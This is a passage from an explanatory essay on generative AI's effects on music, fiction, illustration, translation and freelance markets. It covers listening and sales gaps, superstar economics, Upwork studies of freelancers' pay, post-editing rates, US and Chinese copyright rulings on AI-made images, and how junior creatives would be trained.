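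Many of the AI songs may also get no promotion. A band tells its friends about a new single and plays it at concerts, but an act that uploads 500 songs in a month can hardly do that for each one. Lack of promotion could therefore explain some of the gap between human and AI songs.

People's stated attitudes don't settle the matter either. In a survey by the data company Luminate, about a third of people were indifferent to AI music, while others had become more negative between May and November (Michigan Public, *AI music is flooding streaming platforms*, 2026). An indifferent listener may leave an AI song playing but won't seek one out.

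### Why AI novels do so much better

Novels with substantial AI text earned 11.3 percent of revenue in Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample, many times AI's share of music listening. Part of the difference is that a book counted if at least a quarter of its text was AI-generated, while the song figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks. But even books with more than half AI text earned 7.1 percent of revenue.

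The sample also contained only novels released since 2023, while AI songs compete for plays with all recorded music. If music released since 2024 accounted for a fifth of all listening (an invented figure), AI's 0.3 percent of the total would be 1.5 percent of listening to recent music, still well below the figure for novels.

AI novels may sell better because their authors don't disclose the AI text, but this can't explain why they do so much better than AI songs. Most people who heard AI songs on Spotify and Apple Music in early 2026 didn't see a label either.

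A better explanation may be that people replay songs more than they reread novels. Someone who reads three romances a week seldom rereads them and constantly needs new ones, while a listener can play the same album for 30 years. New songs therefore compete with old favourites in a way that new romances mostly don't. A person who knows the genre may also have contributed a lot to a novel with 60 percent AI text, whereas a fully generated song may have needed only a one-sentence prompt.

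### Data that could settle it

A streaming service could find out why people play so few AI songs by running an experiment. It would recommend AI songs and songs by equally unknown human musicians to randomly chosen listeners, some of whom would see labels. Each explanation predicts a different result:

| If the main reason is that... | Without labels, people would... | With labels, people would... |
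|---|---|---|
| People find AI songs less enjoyable | Skip AI songs more often | Skip AI songs more often |
| People object to AI as such | Skip both kinds equally | Skip AI songs more often |
| People rarely come across AI songs | Skip both kinds equally | Skip both kinds equally |

To test the effect on books, Amazon could show some customers which novels contain AI text and see whether they buy fewer of them.

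Spotify may already have the data for a rougher test. It is starting its reviews with artists whose audiences are above a certain size. Acts just above that size risk getting the badge and losing recommendations, while similar acts just below it are unaffected unless they declare themselves. If the two groups' play counts were similar until September and then diverged, the new policy would be the likely cause.

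That comparison alone couldn't separate the effect of the badge from the effect of the exclusion, because both start at the same time. But Spotify also knows how each listener reached a song. If an act lost only the plays that came from recommendations, the exclusion would be responsible. If people who searched for the act by name also stopped playing it once they saw the badge, they would be reacting to the badge.

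## Whether human judgement gets paid

Many writers, illustrators, editors and translators sell their work to clients for a fee, so they never receive royalties. If the judgement view is right, then as AI makes drafting and drawing cheap, clients will pay higher fees to people who know what is worth drafting or drawing.

Clients can need someone's judgement without paying much for it. A hospital can't run without cleaners, yet it pays them little because many people can do the work. People earn more for their judgement only if few others can match it and clients can recognise it. They must also keep the gain, instead of losing it to a platform, an agency or anyone who can copy the result.

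### Why a few people may gain while most do not

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained how a small difference in talent can produce an enormous difference in income. *Perfectly Competitive Superstars* (Clement, 2002) summarises his argument. First, lesser talent is a poor substitute for greater talent, since several mediocre singers don't add up to one outstanding performance. Second, some technologies let one person serve an entire market.

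Suppose 1,000 people want to hear a singer, and nearly all slightly prefer Anna to Beth. If each singer can perform for only 500 people, both fill their halls and Anna earns a little more. If both sell recordings at the same price, almost everyone buys Anna's. Her income nearly doubles and Beth loses almost all of hers, even though neither sings any differently.

The economist Moshe Adler doubts that talent explains stardom. He points out in *Stardom and Talent* that, in Rosen's model, a star can be both very popular and very rich only if she is better than her rivals by just the right amount. If many artists were equally good, competition would push the price down to cost, and the star would be popular but poor. If she were far better than everyone else, she would charge a high price and sell to only a fraction of the audience. Adler thinks many artists have enough talent to be stars. On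 that view, someone with excellent judgement may earn very little because another person became famous first.

Rosen's argument applies to judgement only if one person's choices can reach many buyers. A novelist with a following can use AI to release more books, and an art director can oversee more campaigns if she no longer waits for drawings. Both may take work from people who are almost as good. An editor who has to read every manuscript can't expand like this, which limits her income but leaves work for other editors.

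### Which tasks the machine takes over

Computers transformed the work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks, with opposite results. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, give these figures for the United States, with pay adjusted for inflation:

| | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
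| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Software took over the accounting clerks' easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and left them with the problems that needed specialised knowledge. Fewer people could do the job, and those who could earned more. Software took over the inventory clerks' harder tasks, such as working out prices, and left them with counting and stocking. Almost anyone could do that work, so more people took these jobs and pay fell.

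The theory assumes that people who can do hard tasks can also do easy ones, but not the reverse. It also assumes that each worker must be able to do every task in the job that a machine doesn't do. The hardest remaining task therefore determines who can enter the occupation.

Autor and Thompson tested this on 303 American occupations. They used the official description of each task to estimate how much expertise it required, counting rare, specialised words as a sign of expertise. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that when an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, wages rose by 18 percent. Employment tended to fall as expertise rose. They acknowledge that another possible reason for this fall is that software made the remaining workers so productive that employers needed fewer of them. The measure may also suit creative work badly, because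 a task such as "choose the best picture" contains no specialised words and would count as easy even if few people could do it well.

An illustrator discusses a brief, thinks of an image, draws it and prepares the files. If AI only prepares the files, she can spend more time on the difficult parts, and her pay should rise. If AI does the drawing, people who never learned to draw can compete with her, and her pay should fall. She could avoid the pay cut if thinking of a good image is even harder than drawing one, because that difficulty would keep competitors out.

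The same task can be easy in one job and require expertise in another. Autor and Thompson's example is proofreading, which is a minor chore for a professor but skilled work for an editorial assistant. AI that corrects grammar might therefore raise the pay of a senior editor, who can spend the time she saves on a novel's structure, while lowering the pay of a copy editor.

### Why inequality might fall first and rise later

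In the paper that introduced the bicycle model, Agrawal and colleagues predict that AI tools will first narrow inequality and later widen it. Early tools reduce the advantage of people who are good at implementation. As they improve, differences in judgement matter more, because people with good judgement have more uses for the tools.

Suppose Clara draws well but usually notices only one thing to improve in a picture, while David draws badly but notices four. The total is the gain from each improvement multiplied by the number of improvements (all figures are invented):

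| | Clara's gain per improvement | Clara's total | David's gain per improvement | David's total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 20 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 12 |
| Modest tool | 22 | 22 | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| Powerful tool | 30 | 30 | 30 | 120 | 90 |

Agrawal and colleagues use this idea to explain why computers increased inequality over several decades, while AI has often reduced it within the firms that adopted it. They suggest that computers have reached the later stage and AI is still in the early one. This is plausible but hard to test, because they don't say how long the early stage should last. The later rise in inequality also depends on AI not supplying the judgement itself, and they accept that generative AI already supplies some.

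### Freelance work after ChatGPT

Freelance marketplaces show changes in demand quickly because most contracts are short. On Upwork, one of the largest, clients hire people for jobs such as writing a product description or editing a video. Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers there before and after the AI releases of 2022. In Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, they report that freelancers in occupations more exposed to AI got 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less. The losses were larger among experienced freelancers.

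Demirci, Hannane and Zhu studied 1.4 million job listings from July 2021 to July 2023. After ChatGPT's release, demand for easily automated work fell by 21 percent compared with work that relied more on manual skills, according to The Decoder's *Generative AI reduces demand for some freelance jobs*. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that listings for image creation fell by 17 percent after image generators appeared. However, *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) notes that Liu and colleagues found no fall in image work on Upwork, while Hui and colleagues found that design and art freelancers lost jobs and pay.

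Those studies cover only the first, much weaker models. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a later study by economists at OpenAI and Upwork, compares what people do with ChatGPT and what clients hire freelancers to do. Both companies have an interest in showing that AI and freelancers can coexist, but the study found that content writing fell from about 1.8 to 1.3 percent of Upwork postings between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. Art and illustration fell from about 1.2 to 1.1 percent, while video and animation rose from 8.6 to 10 percent.

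A smaller share doesn't have to mean fewer jobs, because the total can grow. But in the two years from early 2023, postings for content writing fell more than twice as fast as postings overall. Content writing is one of the most common uses of ChatGPT, which suggests many former clients now write their own drafts.

Results for American artists as a whole are less gloomy. In the Association for Cultural Economics International's *Creative Work in the Age of Generative AI*, Christos Makridis compares artistic occupations that were more and less exposed to language models, using payroll figures and household surveys that also cover the self-employed. He found no clear early fall in earnings in the more exposed occupations. Working hours responded more than pay did. One explanation he offers is that artists are trying more versions without earning more for them. He also warns that damage could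 appear in hiring and contracts before wages, which would fit the Upwork results.

### Whether clients can recognise good judgement

A client who can't tell a good editor from a poor one has no reason to pay the good one more. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) studies how Upwork clients choose, using 2.26 million contracts that 49,610 freelancers completed between January 2021 and March 2026.

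They used each freelancer's profile, including her description of herself, education, past jobs, reviews and hourly rate, to predict how many contracts she would get each quarter. They then checked whether the usefulness of each kind of information for this prediction changed more after ChatGPT's release in occupations more exposed to AI. Translation is among the most exposed and photography among the least.

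In the most exposed occupations, descriptions, credentials and reviews became less useful for predicting who got work, and price became more useful. Part of the first change is arithmetic, because the method divides up predicted demand, and demand itself fell. So Siddiq and Zhang also compared groups of freelancers directly:

| Change in the most exposed occupations, relative to unexposed ones | Since ChatGPT's release | April 2025 to March 2026 |
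|---|---|---|
| Contracts per freelancer | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contracts of freelancers with strong profiles, relative to those with weak ones | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Contracts of expensive freelancers, relative to cheap ones | −3.2% (could be chance) | −7.9% |

This is the best recent evidence on whether clients pay for ability, and it is discouraging. Clients increasingly treat freelancers as interchangeable and choose the cheaper one. The gap between strong and weak profiles has narrowed, which fits the early stage of the inequality prediction, and it was still narrowing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

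However, a strong profile doesn't necessarily show good judgement. A writer's reviews may mostly praise her clear sentences, which a client can now get from a chatbot. Siddiq and Zhang had to use profiles and hourly rates as they stood in March 2026, and couldn't observe people who had closed their accounts. They also couldn't tell whether individual clients had changed their minds or more price-conscious clients had arrived.

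AI can also hide the evidence that clients once relied on. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied a tool that drafts cover letters for freelancers. Only about 5 percent of applications went out five minutes or more after the AI wrote the draft. Freelancers whose letters were better tailored before they had the tool spent longer editing its drafts. But a tailored letter became a weaker predictor of a client's reply, according to Siddiq and Zhang's summary of the study.

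Illustrators complain about a similar problem that is older than AI. In Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026*, a survey of 403 artists, one says that 30 years of experience let her work faster, but clients want to pay only for "the 'couple of hours' it took". Judgement often makes a job look easy, because an experienced illustrator discards the bad ideas before anyone sees them.

### Pay for correcting and directing machines

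Translators were given machine output to correct before other writers were. The Financial Times article *How AI has de-skilled translation* describes how many agencies stopped paying people to translate subtitles from scratch and began sending them machine translations to correct, a job called post-editing. One subtitler's rate fell from about $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, according to AI Directory's *AI tools changing translation work, cutting demand for humans*, a summary of the newspaper's reporting. If she used to earn $30 an hour by translating six minutes of video, she would now have to correct 20 minutes an hour to earn the same.

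Correcting a machine translation can take as much skill as translating from scratch. A machine can produce a fluent sentence that means the wrong thing, and the translator has to compare it with the original to notice. But agencies pay translators less for corrections, as if most of the work were already done. The savings go to the agency if it still charges its customers the old price, or to the customers if competition forces it to cut prices.

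In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) thinks the same thing is happening to other freelancers. Clients generate a draft, find that it sounds machine-written or contains errors, and hire someone to fix it for less than they once paid for original work. Rajpal relies partly on interviews from an unfinished study. He also cites an experiment in which people paid less for AI-assisted work, even when its quality was the same, because they thought it had taken less effort.

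Chin and colleagues offer the best evidence that some clients pay more. They found that Upwork projects that asked for AI skills, required AI tools or involved improving AI output had fixed budgets about 52 percent higher than other projects in the same field and month. Hourly rates were higher too.

This premium may have little to do with judgement. The most common task in these postings was building chatbots and machine-learning models, which is technical work, and the figures don't list editing or direction separately. The budgets also reflect what clients offered, not what freelancers received. The premium could shrink as more people learn to use the tools.

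Rajpal's and Chin's findings are compatible if clients pay well for whole projects and badly for repairs to drafts. A freelancer who plans a campaign, generates the pictures and takes responsibility for the result is harder to replace than one who fixes the hands in somebody else's picture.

Median self-reported earnings were rising for full-time illustrators in the United States and Britain but falling for part-timers, according to The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025). The best illustrators might be doing well, or low earners might have taken other jobs and become part-time, which would also raise the full-time median. Consistent with the second explanation, more illustrators said they were supplementing their income with work outside the field.

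In Creative Boom's *AI and the future of commercial illustration*, the art director Amber Day says her clients now care more about message and voice than about drawing style, which is easy to imitate. The judgement view predicts this change. But an illustrator in the same article got about £450 for a book cover fifteen years ago and now gets offers of £350, so a change in what clients value doesn't guarantee better pay.

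Freelancers who adopt AI may not keep the gain either. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 freelancers in Bangladesh. Twenty-one used AI, and 13 of those also said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and AI could make one in 15 minutes. Once every designer can work that fast, clients will expect to pay for only 15 minutes of work.

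### What copyright rewards

People can also lose the gain from good judgement if others are free to copy the result. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that prompts alone don't entitle a person to copyright in a work made with AI, because they don't give the user enough control over the output. Revising a prompt many times doesn't change this, since the user is only having the model generate another version. But a person can own the copyright in her own text or drawing if it remains visible in the result, in creative changes she makes to the output, and in her creative selection and arrangement of generated material.

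The Office had applied this approach in 2023 to *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book by Kris Kashtanova with pictures from Midjourney. It protected the text and the way Kashtanova had selected and arranged the words and pictures, but not the individual pictures. American copyright therefore rewards some kinds of judgement and not others. Someone who generates forty pictures and picks the best one doesn't own that picture. If she arranges all forty into a story, she can own the arrangement, although a rival could still reuse any single picture.

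Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, tested a more extreme claim by naming his AI system as the sole author of a picture. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court ruled in March 2025 that an author must be human, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear the case (Faegre Drinker, *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office's Human Authorship Requirement?*, 2026). But Thaler had not claimed to be the author himself, so the ruling didn't settle how much a person has to do to count as the author of work made with AI.

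*Allen v. Perlmutter* may settle whether prompting an image generator can make someone the author of the result. Jason Allen used more than 600 prompts to make *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* with Midjourney, and the picture won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022. The Copyright Office asked him to exclude the Midjourney-generated parts from his claim and rejected the application when he refused, as The Fashion Law reports in *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case*. Allen sued. Each side has asked the federal court in Colorado to rule in its favour without a trial, and the case was still pending in July 2026, according to Romano Law's *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026).

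Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains that Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. In 1884 the Supreme Court allowed copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had chosen the pose, costume and lighting. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a photographer who moves a lamp can foresee the effect, while Midjourney can produce very different pictures from the same prompt. But a street photographer can't foresee who will walk into the frame, and she still owns the copyright in her photograph.

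In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court took a view closer to Allen's. It ruled that a man who had used Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman owned the copyright in it, because he had put enough intellectual effort of his own into choosing and adjusting the prompts and settings. The court ordered a blogger who had used the picture without permission to apologise and pay him 500 yuan, about $70.

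### Where future judges would learn

Editors and art directors usually learned to judge by doing simpler work first. An editorial assistant corrects proofs, writes reports on manuscripts, and sees which of her suggestions a senior editor accepts. If AI does this work, publishers have less reason to hire assistants, and there may eventually be too few people to replace senior editors.

Freelance work shows early signs of this. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* describes a 2025 study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand rose for skilled freelancers but fell for novices in fields that AI complements, such as machine-learning programming. Rajpal points out that freelancers learn mostly from paid work, so a writer who spends her days correcting a machine's errors gets less practice at writing.

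Employers may have given beginners too few chances even before AI. Tervio (2009) argues that firms bid too much for people with a known record and try out too few newcomers. A firm can discover talent only by giving someone a job, and if she turns out to be excellent, its rivals can hire her away. Mediocre but established people therefore keep jobs that more promising beginners might have had. In Tervio's account, known stars can be very expensive even if talent is common, because the industry has tested so few people.

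The problem is worst where production costs a lot, and AI could help by lowering the cost. A studio that would never give an unknown director $20 million might let her make a cheap film with generated scenery. But if she also used a model to choose the shots, the studio would learn less about her talent.

Autor and Thompson expect new forms of training to appear if AI removes the first steps of a career. Medical residencies, legal clerkships and flight simulators all let beginners practise under supervision. Such schemes survive when an expert is valuable enough to repay the cost of training her, which seems more likely for surgeons than for poetry editors.

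AI could also do some of the teaching. Autor and Thompson cite a study of customer service by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, in which an AI assistant helped new staff mainly by letting them master the job sooner. A young writer could likewise have a model criticise her story every evening, which few human editors would agree to do.

But a customer-service agent soon finds out whether she solved the customer's problem, while an editor may wait two years to see how readers receive a novel. A model is also a doubtful guide to fiction if it predicts readers' preferences only slightly better than chance, as general-purpose models did in *Beyond Correctness*. Freelancers in a study that Rajpal cites used AI to plan their learning and explore unfamiliar skills, but they didn't trust it as their main teacher. They had to check what it told them, which is hardest for someone still learning.
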